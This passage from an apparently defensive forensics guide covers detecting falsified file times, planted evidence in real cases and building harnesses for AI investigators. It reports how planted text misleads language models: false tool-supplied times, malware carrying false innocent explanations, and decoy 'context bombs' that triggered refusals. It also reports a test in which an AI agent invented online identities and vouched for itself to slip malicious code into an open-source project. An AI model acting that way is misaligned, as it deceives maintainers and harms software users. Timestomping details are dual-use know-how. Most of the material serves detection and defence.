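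HunterAgent reports confirmed links separately from inferred ones and stops with "insufficient evidence" when a path depends on too much inference. With 70% of the log data missing, it stopped in 95.7% of investigations. As a result, it recovered only 27% of the true links, compared with 82% when 30% of the data was missing.

The check for impossible links wouldn't expose a well-made false story, because everything in the story could have happened. In a test where an attacker added false network records designed to match a suggested link, the share of HunterAgent's links that were correct fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. The program could confirm a false link because a planted record matched it. HunterAgent relies on at least one source surviving outside the attacker's control, so an investigator has to identify that source before accepting a link as confirmed.

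For each inferred link, the report should state which record is missing, why the model chose this link over the alternatives, and who could have written the evidence for it. In the download example, the browser history would be weak evidence if the intruder had controlled the employee's computer. A network sensor's record of the file the employee actually downloaded could confirm the link or rule it out.

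## Checking whether file times were falsified

An intruder can also mislead an investigation without deleting anything, often by timestomping a malicious file so that its recorded times look old. *Trouble With Time* (2026) gives two examples. The malware POSHSPY gave the programs it downloaded dates before 2013, to evade detection methods that consider a file's age. UPSTYLE restored the original file times after it acted, which hid the tampering. According to Inversecos' *Defence Evasion Technique*, a blog post on detecting timestomping, the North Korean group Lazarus copied the time of Windows' calculator program onto its malicious files.

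### How one false time hides a file

Investigators often build timelines with Plaso, an open-source program. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) describe how it works in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*. Plaso goes through a disk image, reads every type of artifact it recognizes, ignores the rest, and puts the times it finds into one list. One disk can produce several million entries, because a single user action creates many small ones.

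That is too much for a model to read at once. Studiawan and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 2,000 lines and suggested dividing longer timelines by period or type of event. Newer models can read more, but the investigator or the harness still has to select what to show them.

Suppose the first alert came on 17 November 2026, and the harness gives the model all entries from 10 to 24 November. If the intruder has changed a malicious file's times to March 2021, the file may not be in that list, and the model would then have no chance to notice that the date is false.

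If the false time falls inside the period under investigation, the file appears in the wrong place in the timeline, and order alone can influence a model. In *ChronosAttack*, Vashagh (2026) delayed genuine tool responses so that models received the same evidence in a different order. In vulnerable settings, this moved GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly toward the decision the attacker wanted. Gemini 3.6 Flash moved the other way, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was more stable. Vashagh didn't falsify any times, but a false time in a sorted timeline also changes the order in which a model reads the evidence.

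### The two sets of times in Windows

NTFS, the usual Windows file system, keeps a record for every file in the master file table. Each record contains two sets of four times: when the file was created, last modified and last accessed, and when the record itself last changed.

| | $STANDARD_INFORMATION | $FILE_NAME |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Windows, and any program with permission to change the file | Windows only |
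| When it changes | During normal use, or when a program sets a time | When somebody creates, renames or moves the file |
| Where the new values come from | The system clock, or the program | The $STANDARD_INFORMATION set |

The standard check is to compare the file's two creation times. If the $STANDARD_INFORMATION time is years earlier than the $FILE_NAME time, a program probably set it after the file reached the disk. A second check is to examine the fractions of a second, which NTFS stores to seven decimal places. The tool Timestomp leaves all seven at zero, which would rarely happen by chance.

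An intruder can defeat both checks. Windows copies the first set of times into the second when a file is moved, so a false creation time can end up in both. Inversecos demonstrated this with a file created in April, which ended up with a creation date of 19 May 2020 in both sets. Newer tools can also write realistic fractions of a second. *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability* (Palmbach and Breitinger, 2020) tested three tools, two of which could do this.

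Ordinary software can also produce file times that fail these checks. An installer or archive program may give a file the times stored in its package, so a 2021 program installed yesterday can have one creation time from 2021 and another from yesterday. The ZIP format traditionally stores times in two-second steps, so unpacked files can also have zeros for the fractions of a second.

Galhuber and Luh found in *Time for Truth* that some applications do not follow the expected time rules. Singh and Gupta warn in *Analyzing Windows Subsystem for Linux Metadata to Detect Timestamp Forgery* that Linux tools running inside Windows leave their own patterns, which investigators also have to consider.

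Program files also contain a compile time, which normally shows when a developer built the program. It is a poor guide to when the file arrived. Attackers falsify it to hide how long they have been working on their malware. *Trouble With Time* also describes how it can be wrong by accident, when a developer builds software on a virtual machine and keeps restoring the machine to an earlier state, which resets its clock.

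### One file worked through

In this invented example, an investigator finds a program called syncsvc.exe on an employee's laptop after an alert on 17 November 2026.

| Record | Content | Could the intruder have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| $STANDARD_INFORMATION creation time | 9 March 2021, 10:22:41 | Yes, with permission to change the file |
| $FILE_NAME creation time | 17 November 2026, 02:14:08 | Yes, indirectly |
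| Change journal | File created at 02:14:08, metadata changed at 02:14:31 | An administrator can delete the journal |
| Neighboring file records | Most belong to files created between 02:13 and 02:15 that night | Difficult while Windows is running |
| First-execution trace (Prefetch) | Program first ran at 02:14:52 | Yes, by deleting the trace |

The **change journal** is NTFS's log of changes to files. Its entries confirm that the file arrived in November and show that something changed the file's metadata 23 seconds later. They don't include the old or new values, so they can't prove that the change was to the creation time.

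The **neighboring records** are weaker evidence. NTFS puts a new file in the first free record, so files created together often have nearby numbers. But it reuses the records of deleted files, which can put a new file among old ones. Palmbach and Breitinger found no useful pattern in the record numbers of their four test files. An earlier researcher's tool used markers of record reuse to detect backdating, but Palmbach and Breitinger could neither find the tool nor reproduce it from the published description.

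The **Prefetch file** shows that the program was on the laptop by 02:14:52.

Four of the five records are consistent with the file arriving at 02:14 on 17 November. They don't prove timestomping, because installing an old program could have left similar traces. The 23-second delay makes an installation less likely, since an installer usually sets a file's times while unpacking it.

The investigator should check what else happened at 02:14:31. In Palmbach and Breitinger's test, the journal recorded changes to each test file's metadata and to the Prefetch file of the tool that altered it in the same second. A match like this would be strong evidence of timestomping. A known installer running at that moment, along with dozens of other new files with old dates, would support the innocent explanation.

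Either way, the timeline should place the file's arrival in November. But all five records are on the same laptop, so the investigator still needs an independent source to confirm the date. This could be a network sensor that recorded the download, or a program-start event that the laptop had already forwarded.

### How well the traces survive tampering

Palmbach and Breitinger changed the times of three files on a Windows 10 virtual machine, using a different tool for each, and left a fourth unchanged. They then examined five artifacts and tried to destroy the evidence in each.

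| Artifact | What it showed | Why it was unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| $LogFile, which Windows uses to recover from crashes | Old and new times for one of the three files | Holds only two to three hours of normal activity |
| Prefetch files | When each tool ran | Anyone with access can delete them one by one |
| Change journal | Metadata changes to all three files | An administrator can delete it, though Windows logs event 3079 |
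| Link files, the shortcuts Windows creates when somebody opens a file | Times that conflicted with the altered ones | Easy to delete, and only the file names were recoverable |
| Event logs | When a user was logged in | Anyone with the rights to clear them can do so, though Windows logs event 104 |

None of the five withstood deliberate tampering. The test was too small to show how often these traces survive in real cases. It also didn't measure how often the checks would flag files whose times had not been falsified.

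One of the five rules that Palmbach and Breitinger propose treats a creation or modification time as suspicious if no user was logged in. That may work on a personal computer, but it would probably cause many false alarms on a server, where services and scheduled tasks create files at all hours.

Their more useful rule is that the time when a file's NTFS record last changed should be close to the time of the latest metadata change in the change journal for that file. *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation* compares existing methods and finds journal-based detection the most effective, although earlier versions mistook some normal events for manipulation.

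*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) reports a later experiment on why convincing tampering is hard. Ten students had two weeks to reverse the apparent order of two events on a running Windows 10 machine. A fictional user had received an email explaining that a certain word referred to illegal material, and had then searched for the word and downloaded pictures. The students had to make the download appear to come before the email, so that the user would seem not to have known what the word meant.

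All ten changed the time of one event and left the other as it was. Three decided against changing the email's time because the mail server might have an unaltered copy. Most concentrated on the browser's or email program's own files, and only a few altered the lower-level file system records. One accidentally set every timestamp to the same value, and others missed some of the file system timestamps.

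The tampering also created new evidence, such as traces of the tools the students used, and removing those traces created more. The experiment suggests that investigators should give more weight to an artifact if copies exist elsewhere, if many other records depend on it, or if its entries are numbered. However, the study didn't test whether examiners would have detected the changes, and a professional intruder could prepare and rehearse such changes.

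### Linux file times and changes to the clock

In *Breaking Time* (SANS Institute, 2025), Allan Kroll tested four ways of changing file times on Linux virtual machines. On the Ext3 and Ext4 file systems, everyday commands could falsify a file's access and modification times. Falsifying its creation time or its change time, which shows when the file's metadata last changed, required a tool for debugging the file system.

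After that tool changed the file times, a copy of the disk showed the false times, but the running system kept showing the old ones until Kroll disconnected the file system or cleared its cached data from memory. An investigator can therefore look for false times by comparing a live file listing with a disk image, but must collect the listing before shutting the machine down.

The tool also failed to update the modification time, so files appeared to have been modified before they were created. Kroll suggests this as a possible sign of tampering, but it is a weak sign by itself because copying a file with its original times preserved has the same effect.

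An intruder can also set the system clock back before creating a file. Kroll found no direct record of the clock change in the Linux system journal, but the machine had created a journal file with the false date and recorded that its time synchronization service had been switched off. The false times appeared on the running Ext3 and Ext4 systems but not in the raw disk data. Kroll couldn't fully explain this difference, so investigators shouldn't yet rely on it.

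On Windows, event 4616 records a change to the system time. Routine clock synchronization also triggers this event, so an investigator should look for large jumps, especially backward ones.

The standard NTFS check, which compares a file's two creation times, fails if someone changed the clock. If the laptop's clock was set to March 2021 when syncsvc.exe arrived, both creation times and the time in the change journal would be in March 2021.

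### Establishing order without clocks

Like the Windows event logs, the change journal numbers its entries in order, whatever the clock shows. Here is how the journal might look, with invented numbers, if the intruder had set the clock back instead of changing the file's times afterward.

| Journal number | Recorded time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7,410,200 | 17 November 2026, 02:13:50 | Browser saves a temporary file |
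| 7,410,296 | 9 March 2021, 10:22:41 | syncsvc.exe created |
| 7,410,392 | 9 March 2021, 10:23:05 | syncsvc.exe closed |
| 7,410,480 | 17 November 2026, 02:14:40 | Browser saves another temporary file |

The sequence numbers place the new file between two things the browser did in November. Sorting the entries by time would hide this, because the two middle entries would move back more than five years. A timeline program should therefore keep the original numbers alongside the times.

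Sequence numbers only establish order within one log. To compare machines, an investigator needs to know how accurate their clocks were. Heinzl and Nissl explain that two timestamps establish an order only if they differ by more than the combined possible error of the clocks:

|t(A) − t(B)| > δ(A) + δ(B)

Here t(A) and t(B) are the recorded times, and δ is the largest possible error in each clock. Suppose a laptop's clock is accurate to within 3 seconds and a server's to within 5. If the laptop records an outgoing connection at 02:14:50 and the server records a login at 02:14:56, the 6-second difference is less than the combined possible error of 8 seconds, so the times alone can't show which event came first.

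Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, in which only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Synchronization may have improved since then, but an investigator should still check the clocks on the machines involved.

When clocks can't settle the order of events, an investigator can sometimes infer it from cause and effect. If a login came through a network connection, the connection must have opened first. The investigator has to establish that the login and connection records concern the same connection, for example by matching addresses and port numbers. Similarly, a program can't run before its file exists, and a process can't act before another process starts it.

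These checks find contradictions, but Heinzl and Nissl warn that forged times can be consistent with one another. They distinguish attackers who can change only file metadata from those who can delete or delay records, control a logger or machine, or control every sensor. If the attacker could change only metadata, a trusted audit log of file operations would still show when a program set the false time.

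### How language models perform on timelines

Studiawan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a timeline of ordinary activity on a Windows 11 machine. They scored its answers with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The model scored 0.077 when it summarized individual events by itself and 0.999 when it ran a program written for the task.

BLEU gives a low score to a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer, so 0.077 probably understates the model's ability. The higher score shows that a model can run a reliable tool and return the result, but not that it understood the timeline, since the program did the analysis.

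*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer, leading models a harder test, using system logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The tasks included detecting when an intruder had moved to another machine, stolen data or set up a way to keep access. Several models did well at detecting data theft, but on the other tasks they often mistook harmless activity for an attack.

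*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models investigate disk snapshots from ten compromised machines. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% on finding the problems and planning repairs. The models reliably found problems that an alert had flagged but struggled with intrusions that had raised no alert. A malicious file with timestamps falsified to look old would be particularly easy to miss if no alert mentioned it.

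Google's Sec-Gemini agent works directly with Timesketch, a timeline analysis program. In *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting*, Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer (2025) tested the agent on data from 100 real compromised systems and reported "high recall and precision", meaning it found most of the relevant records and most of those it picked were relevant.

A timeline can be wrong even when its times are true. Cyber Triage's *DFIR AI 2026 Challenge Winners* (2026) describes a contest entry in which Gemini misread "DC" as a domain controller, a server that manages a Windows network, when it referred to the Windows XP recycle bin. The user caught the error. In an illustration from *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026), a model given incomplete phone data invented activity to fill the gaps, while a human investigator marked the data as missing.

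None of these studies reports how models handle falsified file times. Some of the real systems in the Sec-Gemini test may have contained them, but an overall score can't show whether the agent noticed them. *SecRespond* includes one machine on which the attacker removed traces, but its list of attack techniques doesn't name timestomping (falsifying file times).

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) appears to report the closest published experiment. It tested whether coding agents running gpt-6.1-sol would accept a false current time. A false date in a note changed none of their decisions in 30 runs, because the model could check the system clock. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs with the true time, they used the correct date.

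A forensic program that reports a file's creation time is also a tool, so a model may accept a falsified file time just as readily. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment concerned certificate renewals and rules about when to release software, not old files. But a model investigating a file can't consult a clock to learn when the file arrived. It has to look for other records, and may not do so unless the harness requires it.

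### Checks that ordinary code should run

Ordinary code should check file times, just as it should check hashes and compare logs. *Ring-0 by Default* also recommends running time-dependent checks outside the model. The harness can check every file's times before giving the model the timeline.

| Check | Result to give the model |
|---|---|
| Search all recorded times, journal entries and first runs for the period | Every file with activity in the period, including files with old creation times |
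| Compare the two NTFS creation times | Both times and the difference between them |
| Compare the record's last change with the change journal | Match, mismatch or no journal entry |
| Compare sequence numbers with recorded times | Any point where the clock seems to run backward |
| Look for impossible orders | For example, a program that ran before its file's creation time |
| Check how far back each source goes | Its first and last entries, and any sign that somebody deleted it |

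The first check matters most, because it keeps a backdated file from disappearing before the model starts work. The last check helps the model interpret a missing journal entry, since a full journal discards its older entries.

The harness should attach the results to the file's entry in the timeline so that the model has to read them, because it could skip a check that was left in a separate tool. The harness can also reject any finding that relies on a file time without mentioning the check's result.

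Requiring findings to cite real evidence isn't enough to catch falsified file times. In SANS Institute's 2026 contest for forensic agents, the winning harnesses rejected findings that didn't trace back to a real artifact. A finding based on a falsified creation time would pass that check, because the false time is recorded on the disk.

Results should use neutral wording, such as "creation times differ by more than five years", because a label such as "timestomped" would be wrong for many installed programs. The model can then search for an installer or archive that was active at the same moment and might explain the difference.

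*Reconstructing Timelines from NTFS Timestamps to File Histories* (2023) presents a program that finds every sequence of file operations, including various kinds of forgery, that could have produced a file's current times. If several histories remain possible, the report should give the range of dates they allow instead of a single date. For syncsvc.exe, it could say: "The file was on the laptop by 02:14:52 on 17 November 2026. Its 2021 creation time is not reliable evidence of when it arrived."

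## Finding out who put a file on the machine

A correct arrival date doesn't show who put a file on a machine. If an intruder copies a stolen customer list into an employee's documents folder, the list is a real artifact with a genuine path, contents and hash. A second forensic program will find the same file, but that doesn't show who made it or why it is there. A model investigator could cite the file accurately and still blame the wrong person, even in a harness that requires every finding to point to a real artifact.

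In two criminal cases, the accused said that documents had been planted, and the defense hired Arsenal Consulting, a US digital forensics company, to examine them.

### The letters on Rona Wilson's laptop

In April 2018, police in Pune, India, seized a laptop from the activist Rona Wilson. Wilson was accused of instigating violence at a commemoration of the Battle of Bhima Koregaon, belonging to a banned communist party, and plotting to assassinate the prime minister. The ten documents most important to the prosecution were in a hidden folder on the laptop.

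In *Report I*, Arsenal's president, Spencer (2021), dated the break-in to 13 June 2016. Someone using the email account of a co-defendant, Varavara Rao, had repeatedly urged Wilson to open a document. Opening it led to the installation of NetWire, a program for controlling a computer remotely. The intruder kept access for 22 months, until the police took the laptop.

Spencer looked for a connection between the malware and the documents, because the presence of malware on a computer doesn't prove that it delivered a particular file. File system records showed that all ten documents had arrived during the intruder's sessions. One letter arrived 57 seconds after midnight on 6 April 2018, in a session that lasted about 90 seconds. Nine of the ten documents had come in compressed archives. The intruder unpacked archives with a temporary copy of an unpacking program, sometimes renamed "Adobe.exe",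 although Wilson already had an older version of the same software.

Spencer found no sign that anyone had ever opened the ten documents or their folder. Windows normally gives a document an object identifier when a program creates it or somebody first opens it, and none of the ten had one. The missing identifiers are weak evidence by themselves, because a copied file doesn't inherit the identifier, and a user could have copied the documents without ever opening the copies.

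Word 2010 or 2013 produced some of the most incriminating PDFs, but Spencer found no trace on the laptop of any version later than Word 2007. This is evidence against the claim that Wilson wrote them there, but it doesn't rule out that someone else wrote them and sent them to Wilson.

The most direct evidence came from the laptop's antivirus software, which had recorded which programs started which others. In a follow-up on 24 more files, Spencer (2021), in *Report II*, reconstructed this sequence from 11 January 2018:

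1. NetWire started when a user logged in.
2. NetWire opened a command prompt.
3. The command prompt started the renamed unpacking program, which failed because the intruder had left out quotation marks around a file name.
4. The intruder corrected the command and unpacked further archives.
5. The unpacking program wrote one of the disputed PDFs to the hidden folder.

Spencer connected 22 of the 24 files to NetWire. The other two were photo archives in a video program's folder. Spencer called them suspicious but did not attribute them to the intruder. The Register (2021) reports that Arsenal also found 14 documents that NetWire had delivered to a hidden folder on the laptop of another defendant, Surendra Gadling.

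India's National Investigation Agency, which was prosecuting the case, said an official forensic examination had found no malware on Wilson's laptop. Other examiners could settle that disagreement, because Spencer gives the locations of two copies of NetWire on the disk and two in the antivirus program's quarantine. In January 2025 the Bombay High Court granted Wilson bail after more than six years in jail without a trial. The court did not decide whether somebody had planted the files, and Spencer's reports don't name the intruder.

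### The Balyoz discs

In January 2010 a Turkish newspaper reported that army officers had planned a coup called Balyoz, or Sledgehammer, in 2003. The Turkish Constitutional Court's judgment in *Sencer Başat and others* (2014) describes how the reporter gave prosecutors CDs, DVDs, tapes and 2,229 pages of documents. The reporter had received the CDs from an anonymous source, so prosecutors could not trace them to the computer that made them.

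Two of the CDs, numbers 11 and 17, had creation dates in March 2003. Arsenal Consulting's *Preliminary Report* (2012) found 67 documents on them with last-saved dates in 2002 or 2003 that referred to Calibri, a typeface Microsoft first released to the public in mid-2006. Nine presentations dated to the same period referred to file format definitions that Microsoft first used in Office 2007. Arsenal concluded that nobody could have made the CDs before mid-2006.

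A document can refer to Calibri even if none of its visible text uses the typeface, so a forger could easily miss the reference. According to Boston University, an Arsenal analyst checked it by spending weeks finding knowledgeable people at Microsoft and testing the versions of Office in use in 2003, rather than relying on the release date alone.

The text also contained anachronisms. Reuters' *Turkish court acquits remaining military officers over alleged coup plot* reports that it referred to a drug company by a name the company did not use until 2008.

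Arsenal also examined a hard drive on which 120 files and folders had creation dates in April 2004. It told the Chelsea Record that the files and folders could not have been created before 28 July 2009, and that somebody had probably attached the drive to a computer whose clock had been set back.

The court convicted 325 people in September 2012 and later defended the documents as authentic. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces*, the court reasoned that using a document burned to a CD in 2003 on a computer with Office 2007 makes it look as if Word saved it in 2007, and said experts had confirmed this. Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler's *Turkish court provides (lack of) reasoning behind Sledgehammer verdict* (2013), written by a defendant's family, complains that the court refused to appoint its own experts to test the forgery claims.

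The court's explanation doesn't account for the 2003 dates on the CDs. Opening a document can't add a typeface to a copy already burned to a CD. If somebody had updated genuine 2003 documents in Office 2007 and then burned them, the text might be old, but the CDs' 2003 dates would still be false.

After the Constitutional Court found that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, a new court acquitted 236 people in March 2015. Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Turkey's landmark coup case was fake, court says* quotes the new court's finding that CDs 11 and 17 "were created as fakes."

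An appeals court later overturned seven of the acquittals because of voice recordings, and Turkish Minute's *Turkey's top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers* reports that six retired officers eventually received final prison sentences. Proving that a document is forged removes it from the case, but investigators still have to assess the other evidence separately.

### Tracing a file to its source

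The same checks work for an ordinary company intrusion. An investigator should run them on any file that seems to incriminate somebody.

| Check | Useful records | What could mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| How did the file arrive? | Downloads, emails, attached drives, archives deleted soon afterward | Backup and file-sharing programs also deliver files without the owner's involvement |
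| Which process wrote it? | Program-start and file-creation events, preferably forwarded ones | An intruder who controls the owner's desktop remotely can use the owner's normal programs |
| Did anyone open it? | Object identifier, lists of recent files | People keep files they never read, and an intruder can open a file to leave traces |
| Did its format exist on its claimed date? | Typefaces, format versions, names in the text | Somebody may have saved a genuine old document again in newer software |
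| Are traces of honest use missing? | Drafts, temporary files, emails about the file, software that could have made it | Old records expire |

A file may lack traces of use because the records have expired. The antivirus software on Wilson's laptop normally kept its program records for about a week, so Spencer had to recover older ones from backups, saved memory and deleted space. To check for this, an investigator can compare the suspicious file with a document that the owner certainly worked on in the same month. If that document left drafts and recent-file entries but the suspicious one left none, this suggests that the owner didn't work on the suspicious file. If neither left any, the records have probably expired.

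Finding malware shouldn't automatically clear the owner, who may have created the file before or during the intrusion. For the customer list, a careful finding might read, "A remote-control program wrote this file at 02:31. No available record shows that the employee opened it." If the process record is missing, the report should say that nobody knows who put the file there. Whenever a finding names a person, the harness can require entries for how the file arrived and which process wrote it, and accept "unknown" for either.

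### Decoys and false trails

Intruders can also plant files to waste an investigator's time. Spencer found that Wilson's intruder had occasionally copied genuine documents into the hidden folder, probably to hide the forged ones among them. In March 2018 the intruder copied nine of the ten main documents to Wilson's thumb drive. About six hours later, the intruder created dummy folders there and moved the documents into a new folder.

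The dummy folders helped the investigation because their names matched those of folders on the laptop, inside the folder from which the intruder had first launched NetWire. The way a decoy was made can connect it to the rest of the intrusion.

Another kind of decoy is **spare malware**, an easily found program that the intruder leaves in the hope that the company will remove it and close the case. The investigator should check whether the program accounts for all the known activity. If it arrived on Tuesday but a network sensor recorded stolen data leaving on Monday, the intruder had another way in. Finding one malicious program can give false reassurance even when it isn't a decoy. The antivirus program on Wilson's laptop had quarantined a copy of NetWire identical to one that was still active when the police arrived.

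A **false trail** can lead to the account of someone who wasn't involved. The emails that infected Wilson's laptop came from Rao's account, but Spencer attributed them only to "the person using Varavara Rao's email account". He wanted to examine Rao's devices before explaining how that person got in. A model should be as careful to name the account rather than its owner. The email provider's login records may show an unfamiliar IP address or device, and the owner can say where they were at the time.

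The intruder wants the investigator to chase every lead to its end. The investigator can instead start with leads that an independent source connects to known harm, set a time limit for the rest, and list the unfinished ones in the report.

### The "context bombs" tests

Defenders use decoys too, and their tests provide some of the best evidence of how false information affects a model during a task. In *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), Tracebit gave seven models two hours to attack an Amazon cloud environment, starting from a low-privilege account. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in the results.

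Every environment contained canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when somebody touches them. Tracebit then added nine more deceptions, which it calls context bombs, separately and together. They included a fake security test report, an encrypted file that took effort to crack, and a recovery service that kept agents waiting. Tracebit ran each model about ten times per condition, for 773 runs in total, each in a fresh environment. A run succeeded if the agent reached at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

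The fake report, which described real targets as canaries, is the closest of these to a planted claim. With only this report added, successful runs by GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

*Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes an earlier Tracebit test that instead used text meant to trigger a model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse to continue.

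| Test | What the planted text did | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, five models | Triggered safety refusals | Administrator access in 57% of runs | 5% |
| October, fake report, four models | Described real targets as canaries | Success in 39 of 40 runs | 2 of 40 |
| October, all nine deceptions, seven models | Combined false information, slow tasks and persuasion | Success in 70 of 71 runs | 13 of 70 |

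Tracebit excluded refusals from the October results, so refusals can't explain the effect of the fake report. But a warning also implies that agents should stay away, and the test had no version with a true report. Cox mentions that in earlier tests, just warning agents about possible deception had made the worst outcomes less likely. Some of the drop may therefore come from general caution.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, was harder to stop. It still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs against all nine deceptions, though they lengthened its average run from 9 minutes to 81. Tracebit found that it reached objectives sooner when it had the fake report. GLM 5.3 reached an objective in all ten runs with the encrypted file, but its average time to the first one rose from 4.0 minutes to 31.2.

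Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat fake targets as real. rud.is (2026) describes a test by the security company Horizon3, in which 21 models read 174 invented system snapshots and marked what looked worth attacking and what looked like a trap. The models fell for about 78% of the traps, compared with about 37% for people. They also found many more of the real vulnerabilities, so they may have fallen for more traps partly because they were more willing to mark anything as worth attacking.

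### From attacking agents to investigating agents

The fake report would probably have less effect on an investigator. An attacker who touches a canary risks discovery and can easily choose another target, so it makes sense to avoid a doubtful one, but an investigator risks little by examining a file described in a note as a decoy. Tracebit also controlled the whole environment, whereas an intruder may be unable to alter the records that contradict the note.

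Tactics that waste time are more likely to work on investigating agents too, because these agents also have limited time and money. An intruder could leave a large encrypted archive with nothing useful inside. In one of Tracebit's runs, a decoy service produced 825 pages from the same six fragments. A harness can stop the work when several steps in a row produce no new evidence, and ask a person whether to continue.

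Performance on ordinary cases won't reveal either weakness. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, point out that evaluations usually test whether agents can use their tools correctly, not what happens when the tools return false information. An organization can test its model investigator by adding a false report to a copy of a solved case and checking which evidence the model no longer opens. In live cases, the harness can log each item the model skips and the reason it gives. If that reason comes from a file on the compromised machine, somebody should examine the item anyway.

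## Testing an innocent explanation

An investigator who knows which program wrote a file and which account ran that program still has to decide whether the activity was innocent. Intruders often supply an innocent explanation in advance. They can suggest one by using a familiar file name or an ordinary administrative tool, or state it in a maintenance note or change ticket.

### Disguises that come with an excuse

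Masquerading relies on the reader to come up with an innocent explanation. A program named like a Windows service seems to belong to Windows, and a scheduled task called "update" seems to keep some software current. The names don't prove either explanation, because whoever created the program or task chose them.

Other details are harder to imitate. The investigator can check which program the scheduled task runs, which account created it and whether other machines have the same task. A genuine updater usually carries its publisher's digital signature and appears on many of the company's computers.

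Intruders who "live off the land" use legitimate tools, which leaves an investigator less to check. If an intruder uses the same remote-support program as the company's help desk, the program's name, signature and location will look right. The investigator has to find out which customer account the program connects to and whether the help desk has a record of the session.

The hacking group Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, used both methods against US communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. According to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, the group kept access to some networks for at least five years. After breaking in, it logged in with valid administrator accounts and ran tools already on the machines,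 rarely using malware. It also disguised file names and selectively cleared logs.

Before breaking in, Volt Typhoon studied its victims, including their usual working patterns and key IT staff. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, so a search for logins at odd times could have found nothing. In one intrusion, it put an outdated but genuine Microsoft library in an unusual folder. The library's origin would have looked legitimate, so its location was the better clue.

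Government red teams, which attack systems with permission to test them, have also used the method to maintain access without being detected, according to *Identifying and mitigating Living Off the Land (LOTL) techniques*, guidance published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

### Explanations the intruder writes

An intruder can also write the innocent explanation themselves, for example in a maintenance note beside a script or as a ticket number in a task's description, so the words "approved under change 4471" on a compromised machine show only that somebody typed them.

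Finding change 4471 in the company's ticket system strengthens the explanation, but an intruder with a stolen staff account may be able to open a ticket. The best evidence is a second person's approval for this task on this machine, given before the activity. A ticket opened afterward isn't necessarily false, since staff sometimes do emergency work first and document it later.

A false explanation can mislead a model that would reject an order. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) put false explanations inside malicious programs. Their paper is also called *ALIBI* but is unrelated to the code-review study. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 30 of 35 programs benign when they contained these explanations, whereas direct orders changed none of its verdicts. With GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the explanations mostly lowered the severity ratings.

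AI agents can now automatically produce cover stories and false witnesses to support them. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a July 2026 test in which an agent invented online identities to win approval for malicious code in a real open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent vouched for its own work from a second account. The attempt failed, and the test ran with some safety filters switched off, but an investigator should now check who controls a second supportive account before treating it as a second person.

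### One command, two explanations

In this invented example, somebody runs ntdsutil on a domain controller at 02:14. This Windows tool can copy the network's database of accounts and scrambled passwords. An administrator might make a copy to set up another domain controller, but the hacking group Volt Typhoon has used the tool to steal such databases. A note on the server reads "Scheduled maintenance, change 4471."

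The command is the same in both cases, so the investigator has to look at the circumstances.

| Fact | Where to find it | In this case | How an intruder could imitate an innocent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Forwarded logs from earlier months | A real administrator's account, which has never copied the database before | Steal an account that makes such copies |
| Parent process, which started the command | Forwarded program-start events | A command prompt in a remote session; the backup software normally makes these copies | Take control of the backup software |
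| Source machine | Login record, checked against network records and the device inventory | A laptop assigned to the accounts department | Connect through the administrator's computer |
| Time | Forwarded event, checked against the staff and maintenance schedules | Inside the maintenance window | Read the schedule and wait |
| Approved change | Ticket system, including who opened and approved the ticket | Change 4471 exists, but covers a disk replacement on another server | Control both the requester's and the approver's accounts |

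Only the time supports the note, which is the easiest of the five facts for an intruder to arrange. The other four count against it, although each could have an innocent cause. For example, the administrator may have borrowed a laptop during an emergency and entered the wrong ticket number.

The investigator can tell these possibilities apart by asking what else should have happened if the note were true. The administrator should remember the work. If the copy was for a new domain controller, that server should have appeared on the network soon afterward. A network sensor may also show where the copy went. Maintenance could explain copying the database, but not sending the copy to an unknown server outside the company.

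Account history needs particular care when an intruder may have been present for years. CISA believes Volt Typhoon probably copied the Active Directory database from three of one victim's domain controllers over four years. An investigator who found an earlier copy might conclude that such copies were routine, even though the intruder had made that one too. Each earlier copy therefore needs its own explanation, such as a completed backup job.

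Before anyone has spoken to the administrator, the report could read, "The account copied the directory database at 02:14 from a laptop it does not normally use. Change 4471 does not cover this work." It should not yet describe the administrator as an intruder or the copying as maintenance.

A model can make these comparisons only if its tools can access the relevant records. In the university study by Banstola and colleagues, the assistant had no way to learn that students routinely set up network tunnels. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) gave ordinary detection rules access to an on-call schedule, a device inventory and a register of software builds, so they could check some of these facts before a model saw the alert. The company in Canale's study was simulated, and its records were complete. A real device inventory may be months out of date, which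 would make honest staff look suspicious.

### LEGION's innocent look-alikes

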